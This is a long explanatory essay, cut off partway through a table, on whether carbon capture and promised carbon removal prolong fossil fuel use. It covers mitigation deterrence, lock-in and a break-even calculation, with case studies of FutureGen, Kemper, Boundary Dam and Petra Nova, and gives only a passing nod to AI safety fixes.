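# Carbon capture, promised carbon removal and AI safety fixes: when a repair prolongs what it repairs

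## How an add-on fix can prolong what it repairs

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide (CO2) from the exhaust or process gas of a power plant or factory and keeping it underground. Carbon removal means taking CO2 back out of the air and storing it. Governments and fossil fuel companies have promoted both as ways to limit global warming. Critics say that both can delay closures and make the problem look as if someone is solving it. A coal company can keep its plants open by promising to clean them up, and a government that expects to remove CO2 in 2050 can put off closing anything today. Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies similarly claim that safety methods added to existing AI systems prolong society's reliance on those systems. Each dispute involves an incumbent, meaning a company, industry or technology that dominates a system and would lose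 if that system were replaced. Each also involves an add-on fix, meaning a device, method or promise that reduces the system's harm but leaves the system in place.

### Capture, storage and removal

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) keeps new CO2 out of the air, while carbon removal takes out CO2 that is already there. In CCS, an operator separates a fairly pure stream of CO2, compresses it, and sends it to a storage site, usually in deep rock. A coal plant with a perfect capture unit would add no CO2 from its chimney to the atmosphere, but it would take none out either. The same kind of storage can be used for removal if the CO2 comes from the air. Direct air capture extracts it with machines. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) burns or processes plant matter, which drew its carbon from the air as it grew, and stores the CO2 released. Forests and soils also remove carbon, but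 they hold it for decades to centuries, and a fire can release it. Geological storage can last 10,000 years or more, according to the 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

Carbon capture and carbon removal can prolong emissions in different ways. A capture unit serves one plant and loses its purpose if that plant closes, so its owner has a reason to keep the plant running. Removal can happen anywhere and compensate for emissions from any source, so every emitter at once could use it as an excuse to keep emitting.

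The IPCC treats CCS as a critical option for cement and chemicals, and carbon removal as unavoidable if the world is to balance the emissions from farming, aviation and similar sources that remain at net zero. It also states with high confidence that CCS could let people use fossil fuels for longer and so reduce stranded assets, meaning plants and reserves that lose their value before their owners have earned back the cost. It puts the value at risk from limiting warming to about 2°C at roughly $1–4 trillion between 2015 and 2050. Critics and defenders of capture therefore agree that it can prolong fossil fuel use, but disagree about whether the longer use leaves the climate worse off.

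### Mitigation deterrence

Researchers first discussed this worry as moral hazard, an insurance term for people taking more risk when they are, or feel, protected from the consequences. A standard example is that flood insurance encourages building on flood plains. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, use a broader term, mitigation deterrence. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions at their source, and they define mitigation deterrence as the prospect of "reduced or delayed mitigation resulting from the introduction or consideration of another climate intervention".

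Because the definition includes the word "consideration", it covers technologies that deter emission cuts before anyone builds them. It uses "prospect" rather than "outcome", which leaves room for someone to foresee the effect and prevent it. It covers both deliberate and unplanned delay, and leaves open whether the delay does harm. Replacing an emission cut with a substitute might be harmless if the substitute did everything the cut would have done. It does harm when people overrate the substitute, or when the cut would have brought other benefits, such as cleaner air, that the substitute does not provide.

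The moral hazard explanation attributes the problem to a decision maker who misjudges a risk or gambles on it, so the natural remedy is better information. Markusson and colleagues think this overlooks who profits. A promise of future removal can protect the value of oil fields and power stations, and suit a government that would rather not force change, even if every official knows that removal is a poor replacement for cutting emissions. They call such promises defensive fixes, which preserve existing investments instead of opening new ones. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure any actual delay.

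They also anticipate an objection, borrowed from the climate engineering researcher David Keith, who complained that the writer Naomi Klein was trying to solve the problems of capitalism rather than those of the climate. They answer that powerful interests set the original goals, so changing them is fair. A reader who rejects that answer and cares only about tonnes of CO2 can still use the definition.

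### Lock-in and three channels

Deterrence would matter less if better equipment easily displaced the old. Lock-in is the state in which equipment, rules and habits make an existing technology hard to replace. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) blames it for the slow response to climate change and traces it to technologies and institutions that reinforce each other. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a review of later research, distinguishes lock-in of infrastructure, institutions and behaviour. Power plants are locked in largely by sunk costs. Once a plant exists, its owner weighs mainly fuel and upkeep, whereas a replacement also has to earn back its construction cost. Closing a plant early means writing off unpaid capital and expected profits. Future emissions therefore depend heavily on how long plants run. The review cites estimates that the world's existing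 power plants would go on to emit 98 billion tonnes of CO2 if each ran for 20 years, 307 billion at 40 years and 578 billion at 60.

An add-on fix can act on this situation through three channels.

Fitting carbon capture to a power plant can extend the plant's life. *CCS, BECCS and the escape from carbon lock-in* (Vergragt, Markusson and Karlsson, 2011) reports critics' concern about "reinforced fossil fuel lock-in", in which large investments in capture would sustain a fossil energy system to at least the end of the century. The effect is clearest in the United States, where a tax credit known as 45Q pays companies for each tonne of CO2 they store. The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), the climate spending law of 2022, raised the rate for permanent storage from $50 to $85 a tonne. In *Why the IRA's Carbon Capture Tax Credit Could Increase Greenhouse Emissions*, a podcast interview from the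 Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, energy researcher and former US Energy Department official Emily Grubert said that about three quarters of the US fossil fleet would have reached the end of its life by 2035 anyway. But an owner who spends a billion dollars on capture, she said, tends to overhaul the rest of the plant as well, which can add a couple of decades. Because the credit is paid per tonne stored, it also rewards burning more coal. By her calculation, it is worth about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour to a coal plant, compared with roughly 2.6 cents of support for a wind farm.

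The credit runs for twelve years. Capture uses a lot of energy and costs money to run, so once the payments stop, an owner has a reason to switch off the capture unit and keep running the refurbished plant. A spokesman for Minnkota Power Cooperative, which proposed the Project Tundra capture project in North Dakota, told a local newspaper that the company would have no obligation to pay the operating cost after twelve years if capture did not benefit it. Grubert and Sawyer (2022), in *US power sector carbon capture and storage under the Inflation Reduction Act*, add that regulated utilities earn a guaranteed return on their investments, so an expensive retrofit can suit the utility even where wind or solar would cost society less.

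The promise of a technology can justify delaying emission cuts even if nobody builds it. McLaren (2020), in *Carbon Removal*, recalls that climate sceptics used to argue for waiting until cheaper carbon capture, nuclear fusion or new renewables arrived. He argues that as the remaining room for emissions shrinks, promises to cut emissions later lose credibility and are replaced by promises to remove the CO2 afterwards. Markusson and colleagues suggest that incumbents may benefit most if the technology remains a promise, because building a plant costs money. *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs*, a briefing on greenhouse gas removal from Lancaster University's AMDEG project, reports that past promises of CCS on fossil plants had a similar deterrent effect on emission cuts. Some participants in the project's workshops thought the risk was unreal or too small to matter. The researchers still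 want governments to develop removal, with targets separate from those for emission cuts.

A fix can also weaken the case for regulation, because regulators find it harder to ban something that its owners say they are cleaning up. McLaren gives a small example from Britain. A minister defending a public bail-out of the airline Flybe claimed that the airline industry had already decarbonised, basing this partly on offsetting (paying for carbon savings elsewhere).

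The wording of rules can also let an add-on fix prolong what it repairs. At the UN climate talks of 2023, some countries wanted to phase out only "unabated" fossil fuels. The IPCC's use of that word sets a high bar, since its example of abatement at a power plant is capturing at least 90% of the CO2. Climate Analytics' *Unabated* (2023) warned that a weak definition, or none, could again allow fossil fuels on a large scale. In the United States, an earlier version of the 2022 law would have required capture projects to catch at least 75% of a plant's emissions. According to the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, Congress weakened the requirement after lobbying by the Carbon Capture Coalition, whose members include coal, oil and power companies. This sequence does not establish that the lobbying caused the change.

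*Long term effects of CO2 capture and storage*, a study presented to system dynamics researchers, considers both the risk of lock-in and the possibility that capture speeds the transition, because companies resist it less when they can wind down slowly. In *Lost in the mix*, Shackley and Thompson (2012) argue that the problem is the depth of lock-in rather than lock-in itself, since a deeper commitment leaves less flexibility and makes mistakes more costly.

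### A break-even test

A short calculation shows when a longer life does more harm than the fix does good. The plant is invented and serves only as an illustration. Suppose a coal plant would have run R more years. Its owner fits a device that avoids a share c of its yearly emissions, and the plant then stays open D years longer than it would have. Count one year of the plant's original emissions as one unit. Without the device the plant emits R units before it closes. With the device it emits (R + D) × (1 − c). Total emissions rise only if

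D > R × c/(1 − c)

Totals are the right thing to compare, because it is the accumulated amount of CO2 that determines how much warming follows.

Let R be 10 years. If the device avoids 90% of emissions (c = 0.9), the plant would have to run for 90 extra years before its total emissions rose above what they would have been without the device. Grubert says coal plants tend to last about 50 years in all. If the device avoids half, 10 extra years use up the whole saving. If the device is promised but never built (c = 0), any delay in closing the plant raises the total. On this measure, a device that works as advertised does little damage even if it keeps a plant open for decades, and the damage comes from devices that underperform or are never built. Even a modest drop in c greatly shortens the break-even extension. In a reply to a critic, Grubert and Sawyer note that claims for Project Tundra's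 capture rate varied between 90% and 74%. If those were the shares of emissions avoided, the break-even extension for the hypothetical plant would drop from 90 years to about 28.

Two changes bring the illustration closer to the American incentives. First, suppose the owner runs the device for only twelve years at c = 0.9, then switches it off. The device saves 12 × 0.9, or 10.8 years' worth of emissions, so any extension beyond 10.8 years raises the total. With a 20-year extension, the plant would emit 19.2 units instead of 10. Second, suppose the owner keeps the device on but runs the plant harder. If yearly output doubles and the device avoids half the emissions, the plant emits as much each year as it did without the device, so any extension raises the total.

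Grubert and Sawyer built a model of this kind for real US plants, working out the most profitable choice for each plant's owner under six combinations of lifespan and running hours. Emissions from the affected plants ranged from 24% below business as usual, at a cost of $0.4 trillion in tax credits, to 82% above it, at a cost of $3.6 trillion. They present these as possible outcomes given the incentives, not as forecasts. The same device under the same law could therefore lower or raise emissions, depending on how many years the plants last and how many hours they run.

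The test leaves out several things, and they do not all push in the same direction.

- Replacement: the test assumes that whatever takes over from the old plant emits nothing. If a gas plant with 40% of the old plant's emissions would have replaced it, the break-even extension at c = 0.5 rises from 10 years to 50. Varela Varela, Shawhan and colleagues (2024), who simulated US power policies, likewise found that the effect of capture on air pollution depends on which generation it displaces.
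- Fuel supply: capture at the chimney does nothing about methane that escapes from gas wells and pipelines. The unit itself also needs energy, so the plant burns more fuel for the same electricity.
- Leakage: the test treats stored CO2 as stored for good. The IPCC considers that realistic for well-chosen and well-managed geological sites, and less so for forests.
- Delay elsewhere: a retrofitted plant can take the place of new wind or solar capacity. One demonstration project, or the mere announcement of one, may also encourage owners of many other plants to wait, and those plants have c = 0.

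The last item is probably the largest where the promise is grand and the hardware scarce. It is also the hardest to measure.

### The missing comparison

Several kinds of evidence could show that a fix prolonged an incumbent. The most direct would be a plant's owner postponing a closure date recorded before the fix and giving the fix as the reason. Researchers could also compare the plant with similar plants whose owners had no fix available, or look for regulators who cited promised capture when they relaxed or postponed a rule. Experiments can test whether hearing about a fix weakens people's support for emission cuts, though researchers dispute what the results mean. A plant staying open after a retrofit is weak evidence, since it might have stayed open anyway.

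Measuring a fix's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Leaving out that comparison can cause large errors. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule on power plant emissions in 2023, it projected that 126 gigawatts of coal capacity would close between 2023 and 2035 with the rule in place. BNEF, an energy research firm, pointed out that the agency expected 104 gigawatts of that to close even without the rule. Crediting the rule with all 126 gigawatts would overstate its effect on closures in those years almost sixfold. A critic who blames a capture unit for every year that a plant stays open could make the same mistake, because the plant might have run for some of those years anyway.

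Robert Kennedy of the US Energy Department called it "dystopian" for Grubert and Sawyer to assume that owners would switch off their capture units after twelve years, and expected regulation to prevent it. Grubert and Sawyer replied that no such regulation was in force. Kennedy also thought they had underestimated the decline of fossil power, and cited a government projection of 1,200 billion kilowatt-hours from coal and gas in 2050. Their scenarios gave 170 billion with no life extension, 640 billion with twelve extra years and 1,360 billion with twenty, so the government projection was close to their most pessimistic case. Grubert and Sawyer had the stronger argument about the law at the time, but neither side could show what owners would do.

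The baseline has since changed. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) describes how a 2025 US law phased out the tax credits for wind and solar power and restricted the others. With less support for replacements, some old plants could now run longer even without capture. That would raise R in the test, and a working capture unit would then avoid more emissions than under the old law.

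## FutureGen, Kemper and the promise of clean coal in the United States

A device that nobody builds is the worst kind of fix by the break-even test. American coal companies and governments have promised such devices for decades under the name "clean coal", and have spent heavily on them. Congress appropriated nearly $7 billion for carbon capture research and demonstration between fiscal years 2008 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Carbon Capture and Sequestration*. FutureGen in Illinois and Kemper in Mississippi were two of the most ambitious attempts to keep that promise.

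### From scrubbers to carbon capture

"Clean coal" has meant several things. Before climate change became the main complaint against coal, the argument was largely about sulphur, which causes acid rain, and scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of a plant's exhaust. The United Mine Workers of America told the Senate in 2009 that it had fought a ten-year legislative battle to make large coal plants install scrubbers, and had lost. Many utilities met the acid rain limits by switching fuels instead. A miners' union has reason to want add-on fixes because a plant with a working scrubber or carbon capture unit keeps burning coal.

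The Washington Times (2008) reported that "clean coal" covered everything from chemically washing coal to storing its CO2, and that storage was still 10 to 15 years away from American plants. That breadth let promoters call coal 77% cleaner than in 1970, a figure that left out CO2. Type Investigations (2009) noted that none of the country's 616 coal plants was close to carbon-free. Even Ted Venners, whose Colorado company treated coal so that it gave off 8% less CO2, called clean coal an oxymoron.

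The advertising came from the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity (ACCCE), which two older industry groups formed in early 2008. One of them had lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and had argued that CO2 was not a pollutant. Mining companies, utilities, railroads and rural electric cooperatives funded the coalition. According to Mother Jones' *The Coal Industry’s $47 Million PR Spending Spree* (2009), Arch Coal, Consol Energy and Peabody Energy gave $5 million each, Foundation Coal $3 million, Southern Company $2.1 million, and American Electric Power and Duke Energy $2 million each. Duke later left. PR Watch's *Overburn by a Coal Industry Front Group* puts the coalition's 2008 spending at about $38 million on advertising and $9.9 million on federal lobbying.

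The members spent much less on the technology itself. They had committed $3.6 billion to capture research for 2003 to 2017, about $257 million a year, while their profits averaged about $50 billion a year between 2003 and 2008. That is roughly half a cent per dollar of profit, though railroads and utilities earned some of those profits from business other than coal.

PR Watch relayed a reporter's account that the coalition would try to delay emission limits until clean coal was a commercial reality, rather than try to block a climate bill. Making limits wait for the technology would give those who had to use it little reason to hurry. In July 2009 Chris Hobson, a senior vice president at Southern Company, told senators, "I don't think CCS will be widely deployed until 2020 or after." Industry witnesses offered this as a reason not to demand large cuts soon. Meanwhile, the coalition was telling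 the public on its website that some of the technology was "here today".

The coalition's spokesman, Joe Lucas, argued that cleaning coal was the practical course because its use would grow in the United States, and would grow exponentially abroad even if Americans gave it up. The Natural Resources Defense Council also wanted capture developed quickly so that countries such as China, which was building coal plants fast, could use it. It still joined the Reality Coalition, a counter-campaign whose message was that coal could not count as clean until its CO2 was captured and stored (eNewsUSA, *"Clean Coal" Argument Rages On With New Campaign*, 2008).

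### FutureGen, 2003 to 2015

President George W. Bush's administration announced FutureGen in February 2003 as a $1 billion coal plant with almost no emissions. It would generate 275 megawatts, produce hydrogen, and store about 90% of its CO2 underground. The plant would use integrated gasification combined cycle (IGCC), in which the operator turns coal into a gas made up mainly of hydrogen, carbon monoxide and CO2. CO2 is easier to remove from this gas, where it is concentrated and under pressure, than from ordinary chimney exhaust. The operator then burns the remaining gas in a turbine and uses the leftover heat to make steam for a second turbine.

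The Energy Department agreed to pay 74% of the cost and hoped to recover part of that from foreign governments. The FutureGen Industrial Alliance, a non-profit consortium of coal and power companies, agreed to pay the rest. The plant was due to be running by 2012. In December 2007 the Alliance chose a site at Mattoon, Illinois, although the department had advised it to wait until the environmental review formally ended. The department withdrew the following month, saying that costs had roughly doubled.

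The comparison behind that decision was wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explained in *Clean Coal* (2009) that the original $950 million estimate was in constant 2004 dollars, while the later $1.8 billion estimate included inflation through 2017. *US pays price for $500m budget blunder* (Banks, 2009) reported that a House committee put the real increase at about $300 million, from $1 billion to $1.3 billion. The House Committee on Science and Technology noted that the department had already signed an agreement valued at $1.8 billion in March 2007 and had made no new estimate since.

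Bush's officials kept the name FutureGen for a replacement programme that would add capture to several commercial plants. It drew few applications, some of them outside its scope, and by early February 2009 the Energy Department had chosen none. The House committee's report, which Grist quoted, called the original project "nothing more than a public relations ploy" to make the government look active on global warming while it refused to ratify Kyoto. The committee had a Democratic chairman and was judging a Republican administration. The report also said that the energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, strongly disliked FutureGen, which fits neglect better than a plan to prolong a useful promise. According to Type Investigations, Energy Department staff concluded that abandoning the original plant had set capture back by at least a decade.

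Barack Obama's administration revived the project in 2010 as FutureGen 2.0, with about $1 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus law. It dropped the planned IGCC plant and proposed to refit an old power plant at Meredosia, Illinois, for oxy-combustion, which burns coal in oxygen diluted with recycled CO2. The exhaust is mostly CO2 and water vapour, so the CO2 is easy to separate. A pipeline would carry the CO2 about 30 miles to a storage site. The plan was to store 1.1 million tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Funding canceled for clean coal plant*.

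The Congressional Research Service's *The FutureGen Carbon Capture and Sequestration Project* reports that the project's estimated cost rose from $1.3 billion to $1.65 billion. In late 2011 the plant's owner, Ameren, announced that it would close Meredosia because it could not afford to comply with new limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and the Alliance had to take over the capture side of the project. Illinois regulators voted 3–2 in December 2012 to make utilities buy all of the plant's electricity for 20 years. By October 2013 the Alliance had spent only 7.4% of the stimulus money, which would expire in September 2015. Even if construction had started in March 2014, the project would have had to spend about $48 million a month to use the rest in time.

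The Energy Department ended its support in early 2015. It had spent about $202 million of the $1.1 billion it had planned, Fortune (2015) reported. The original project had cost the department another $42 million, bringing the federal total to roughly $240 million. FutureGen never stored any CO2, because neither version reached construction.

GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) found that the FutureGen 2.0 plant had neither completed its construction contracts nor secured commercial financing. It also found that the Department of Energy, at the direction of senior leaders, bypassed its own cost controls for four struggling coal projects, counting FutureGen 2.0's plant and pipeline as two. The department spent nearly $472 million on their definition and design, almost $300 million more than planned, and none of the four was built.

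### Kemper, 2010 to 2017

Mississippi Power, a subsidiary of Southern Company, got much further. Its plant in Kemper County used lignite, a low-grade coal, from an adjacent mine. Two gasifiers of a new design would turn the lignite into gas. The plant would then react the carbon monoxide in the gas with steam to make more hydrogen and CO2, and remove the CO2 with a solvent before burning the rest. *Kemper County Energy Facility* (2017), a fact sheet from the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the Energy Department lab that managed the federal grant, gives the planned capture rate as 65%, or about 3 million tonnes a year. A 61-mile pipeline would take the CO2 to Mississippi oil fields, where operators would inject it to push out more oil, a process called enhanced oil recovery.

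Kemper's budget started at about $2.9 billion and reached about $7.5 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources (2017). E&E News' *Southern Co. suspends $7.5B next-generation plant* reported that the main equipment came in on budget. The overrun came from fitting it together, which took far more piping, wiring and labour than expected. Mississippi Power started the turbines on natural gas in August 2014. Both gasifiers later produced electricity from coal gas, but the company could not keep the system running without interruption. The gasifiers ran for a total of 224 days, never more than 31 days at a stretch.

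Natural gas became cheap, and long-term forecasts of its price fell by more than 70% between 2010, when Kemper won approval, and 2017. On 21 June 2017 Mississippi's utility regulators voted unanimously to seek a settlement under which Kemper would burn only natural gas, and a week later Mississippi Power suspended work on the gasifiers.

Southern's shareholders took the largest loss. They had already lost $3.1 billion, and the Associated Press' *Kemper coal plant efforts suspended* (2017) reported that the company could lose another $3.4 billion if it failed to reach a better settlement. Some shareholders sued the company's directors and officers over the delays and overruns. Customers also paid, through a 15% rate increase that regulators allowed in 2015 to recover $840 million of equipment costs, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Major “Clean Coal” Project in Mississippi Shuts Down*.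 In 2017, regulators insisted that any settlement not raise rates further. Federal taxpayers contributed about $407 million. Around 250 people at the plant stood to lose their jobs.

According to the laboratory's fact sheet, capturing 65% of the CO2 would have made Kemper's emissions about equal to those of a modern gas plant. Mississippi ended up with a modern gas plant anyway, so the climate stood to gain little from the original plan. The comparison leaves out methane leaks from gas supply, which would count against the gas plant, and the extra oil that Kemper's CO2 would have helped produce, which would count against the coal plant. The department still valued the project as an engineering test, because the project had shown that the gasifiers could run on coal at full design rate.

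### Two proposals in 2026

New coal plants in the United States again come with a promise of carbon capture. In June 2026 Donald Trump's administration announced more than $100 million for two proposed plants with carbon capture, one of 1.6 gigawatts in West Virginia and one of 1.25 gigawatts in Alaska. TerraSpark is developing the West Virginia plant (Larson 2026, *A New Coal Plant in the U.S.?*). The money pays for early feasibility studies. It came from funds that Congress had set aside for reducing and capturing carbon emissions, Nilsen reported for CNN in July 2026 in *Trump wants new coal plants built in the US*. Companies finished the last large American coal plant 13 years earlier.

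An independent analysis for the Wyoming Energy Authority, which Nilsen cites, estimated a cost of more than $10 billion for a plant like the West Virginia one and more than $8 billion for one the size of the Alaska project. Before tax credits, that is more than double the cost of a gas plant with capture and more than four times the cost of new solar. The federal grants would cover about half a percent of the two plants' combined cost. Even these estimates may be too low. They work out to a little over $6,000 per kilowatt of capacity, while Kemper cost nearly $13,000 per kilowatt before adjusting for inflation. Kemper's gasifiers were the largest of their kind, so a plant with a conventional boiler might avoid some of that expense.

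Seth Feaster of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis expected that "these plants will never get built". Phil Wagner, an analyst at the energy consultancy McCloskey by OPIS, called capture "not proven" and thought companies would first fit it to gas plants, which are cheaper and have less CO2 to catch. Two coal plants, Boundary Dam in Canada and Petra Nova in Texas, have captured CO2 at commercial scale, so "not proven" is too strong for the equipment, though fairer for the business case. The developers did not answer CNN's questions, and the Energy Department would not say whether either project had outside funding or buyers for its power.

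The department said it had selected the projects competitively and wanted to restore coal as "a cornerstone of the US energy mix". The industry now argues mainly that coal is reliable. Michelle Bloodworth heads America's Power, a trade group whose name was also the slogan in the 2008 advertisements. She said coal plants can run at any hour and in any weather, and data centres for artificial intelligence have increased demand for such power. Two of the newest coal units, Comanche 3 in Colorado and Sandy Creek in Texas, have been out of service for hundreds of days. Bloodworth called them outliers among 20 recent units.

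For a new plant, R in the break-even test is zero, because the plant has no remaining years of operation for the capture unit to clean up. Even with 90% capture, the plant would add CO2 unless it displaced something dirtier. So the climate case for these two plants depends on whether they would replace old coal units or compete with solar farms and batteries.

### What the promise delayed

FutureGen and Kemper offer little evidence that promises of clean coal kept old plants open, though critics say such promises did that and also prevented regulation. Kemper and the original FutureGen were planned as new plants, so neither could extend an old one's life. FutureGen 2.0 could have, because it depended on keeping the Meredosia plant in use. But Ameren closed Meredosia even though the government had allocated about $590 million to refit it.

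Cheap gas explains much of why so little was built. GAO's 2021 review covered eight coal projects that the Energy Department chose from 2009 onwards, of which only Petra Nova ever operated. Of three industrial projects in the same period, two were built and were still capturing CO2 in 2021. Industrial plants did not have to sell electricity in competition with cheap gas, which suggests that the power market was decisive. But the industrial projects were also much smaller, with average budgets of about $360 million against more than $1.4 billion for coal, and the department had screened them more carefully. Gas prices also do not explain the 2008 cancellation, which the department blamed on construction costs.

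The evidence on rules is harder to interpret, and here the critics have a better case. Companies had expected Congress to put a price on CO2, and without one they had no way to recover the cost of capture. An MIT study estimated that capture could compete if emitting CO2 cost about $30 a ton, according to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics. In 2009 the House passed a climate bill that would have limited emissions and given the coal industry $60 billion for capture through 2025, according to Mother Jones. ACCCE, the industry's lobby, fought the bill even though it would have made capture affordable, and the Senate never took it up. American Electric Power, one of ACCCE's funders, then abandoned a capture project in West Virginia, citing the lack of climate legislation.

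The promise of clean coal did not necessarily defeat the law. The Senate had opposed Kyoto unanimously in 1997, six years before FutureGen, and ten coal-state Democrats had said they would oppose an earlier climate bill unless it was substantially changed. Senators from those states had reasons to vote no regardless of the clean coal advertisements. The advertisements may have made a no vote easier to defend by suggesting that a solution was already on its way. Nobody has measured that effect, and the two polls the industry commissioned cannot establish it. In September 2007, 51% of "opinion elites" said coal was not a fuel for America's future. On election day in 2008, 69% of "opinion leaders" said it was. The campaign ran between the two polls, but so did a presidential election and a fuel price spike, and neither poll included a question about climate law.

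The promise also helped regulators. In 2013 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a limit that would have required new coal plants to capture about 40% of their CO2, and it cited Kemper and three other projects as evidence that they could. Of the four, only Boundary Dam went on to capture CO2 year after year. The industry used the technology's immaturity to argue against such limits. Steven Winberg, chairman of the FutureGen Alliance and an executive at Consol Energy, had told Congress in 2012 that an earlier version of the rule would stop new coal plants "before CCS technology is commercially available". According to BloombergNEF's *FutureGen’s Demise Shows Carbon Capture for Coal Faces Woes*, FutureGen served as proof that the Obama administration was still committed to coal while it wrote rules to limit coal use. Here the promise may have made regulation easier to pass, the opposite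 of what critics expect.

In recent years, the government's most direct steps to keep coal plants open have had nothing to do with carbon capture. Trump's Energy Department has ordered several plants, including some that were broken, to run past their retirement dates without requiring them to capture their CO2. Meanwhile, the administration rolled back rules on air and water pollution. It justified these steps by the need for reliable power.

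## Boundary Dam and Petra Nova: two coal plants fitted with capture

FutureGen stored nothing and Kemper ended up burning gas, but two other coal plants have captured CO2 on a commercial scale. Unit 3 of the Boundary Dam station, in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, has done so since October 2014. Petra Nova, a capture plant attached to a coal unit near Houston, Texas, ran from the start of 2017 until May 2020 and resumed in September 2023. Their operators have published tonnages, costs and breakdowns, which provide actual figures for the break-even test.

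### How amine capture works

Both plants take CO2 out of ordinary exhaust after the coal has burned. They use a solution of amines, chemicals related to ammonia that form a weak bond with CO2 when cool and release it when hot. A detailed account of the process is Petra Nova Parish Holdings' *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020), the Texas project's final report to the US Energy Department. The solvent travels in a loop between two towers:

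1. Operators clean and cool the exhaust. Dust and sulphur dioxide would spoil the solvent, and the amine takes up CO2 better at low temperatures.
2. A fan drives the exhaust up through an absorber, a tower filled with packing that gives gas and liquid a large surface on which to meet. Solvent trickles down and picks up the CO2, and the remaining gas leaves at the top.
3. Pumps send the CO2-laden solvent to a second tower, the regenerator or stripper. Steam heats the solvent there until it gives up its CO2, and the solvent then returns to the absorber.
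4. Operators dry the CO2 and compress it until it is nearly as dense as a liquid, then send it down a pipeline.

Steam and the compressor account for most of the energy used in capture. At full load, Petra Nova used about 1.15 tonnes of steam and 170 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each tonne of CO2 it captured. Its electricity demand was about 35 megawatts, more than half of it for the compressor.

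Boundary Dam's engineers get that energy by taking steam from Unit 3's own turbine, where it would otherwise generate electricity. The unit was originally rated at 150 megawatts. With capture it supplies 115, according to the IEA's *Boundary Dam carbon capture project in Canada* (2023). This drop of nearly a quarter is only a rough measure of the output lost to capture, because SaskPower, the province-owned utility, rebuilt the turbine at the same time.

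Petra Nova's owners instead built a separate gas-fired plant to supply steam and power, and sold the surplus electricity. This avoided reducing the coal unit's output, but the gas plant's own CO2 was not captured. The project's fuel figures imply that the gas plant emitted roughly 1,250 tonnes of CO2 a day at full load, assuming the usual 53 kilograms per million British thermal units of gas. The capture plant caught about 4,700 tonnes a day. Subtracting the gas plant's emissions cuts the share of treated CO2 that the project avoided from 92% to about 68%. This somewhat understates the project's performance, since part of the gas made electricity for sale. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a critic of carbon capture, also counted other emissions on the site and estimated in *The ill-fated Petra Nova CCS project* (2025) that the overall rate may be as low as 55% to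 58%.

### Boundary Dam Unit 3

SaskPower conceived the project in 2005, when Unit 3 was nearing the end of its working life and the federal government was preparing limits on coal plants. It compared capture with a new gas plant, but it worried about the price and supply of gas and had cheap lignite close by. The International CCS Knowledge Centre's *A Decade of CCS* (2025) gives the total cost as C$1.5 billion, of which the federal government paid C$240 million. SaskPower founded the centre with the mining company BHP, so its account is close to the operator's own.

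About 60% of the money went on capture equipment, which cost only 4% more than the initial estimate. Much of the rest went on the power plant. This fits Emily Grubert's observation that owners who pay for capture tend to overhaul everything else. But the overhaul may not have depended on capture. Electricity Forum's *SaskPower delays "clean coal" power* reported that SaskPower had decided to rebuild the unit so that it could take capture equipment, but was waiting for the federal rules before deciding whether to install any.

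The plant was meant to capture 90% of the unit's CO2 and a million tonnes a year. It has never captured a million tonnes in a calendar year. Breakdowns stopped it several times in 2015, and SaskPower had to pay C$7.3 million in penalties to Cenovus Energy, the oil company buying the CO2, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *SaskPower says it won't start more carbon capture projects*. Impurities in the exhaust degraded the solvent, particles built up in the equipment, and heat exchangers failed with no backups. SaskPower had tested the process for only three months, too short for slow solvent damage to show, before building it 7,000 times larger. A compressor motor failed in 2021, causing another long outage.

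Performance has since improved. The plant caught 749,035 tonnes in 2022 and 848,388 in 2024, its best calendar year according to SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2025). It caught 721,239 tonnes in 2025, when SaskPower shut the unit for a planned overhaul. SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2026) puts the total since 2014 at 7,327,868 tonnes, an average of about 650,000 a year. The plant caught another 346,000 tonnes in the first half of 2026, and a second overhaul began in late May.

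The Knowledge Centre nevertheless reports a capture efficiency above 90%. That figure covers only the exhaust that operators send to the capture plant under normal running conditions. When the capture plant breaks down, they can send the exhaust up the old chimney and keep generating electricity.

### Capture or closure

Under the federal rule, in force since July 2015, the owner of an ageing coal unit had to either fit capture or close the unit on a set date. Unit 3 was over 40 years old, and the retrofit let SaskPower keep running it, according to the greenhouse gas technology research programme IEAGHG (2015). The government later announced that it would phase out coal power without capture by 2030, and Unit 3 could stay open under that plan too. The IEA expected the refitted unit to run for another three decades.

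SaskPower faced the same choice with Units 4 and 5, which had to close at the end of 2021 and 2024 unless it fitted capture. This time, after nearly four years of running a capture plant at the site, it decided that a second one was not worth building there, and on 9 July 2018 it announced that it would retire both units. Dustin Duncan, the provincial minister responsible for the company, told DiscoverMooseJaw that capture would cost more than a gas plant because gas was cheap. The units were also small and almost 50 years old, and needed expensive refurbishment before they could take capture equipment. Duncan thought the newer Shand station might offer a better business case.

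The rule's closing dates give an estimate of R, the number of years the unit would have run anyway, for the break-even test. If Unit 3 would have closed at the end of 2021, like Unit 4, R is about seven years from the opening of the capture plant. This assumption is generous to capture, since a later closing date makes it look better. Thirty years of operation would then be an extension of about 23 years.

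The share of emissions avoided, c, depends on the tonnage. If a million tonnes is 90% of the unit's yearly CO2, the unit produces about 1.11 million tonnes a year and would have emitted about 7.8 million tonnes in seven years without capture.

| Share captured | Break-even extension | Emissions over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, the design | 63 years | 3.3 million tonnes |
| 76%, as in 2024 | 23 years | 7.9 million tonnes |
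| 59%, the average for 2014–2025 | 10 years | 13.8 million tonnes |

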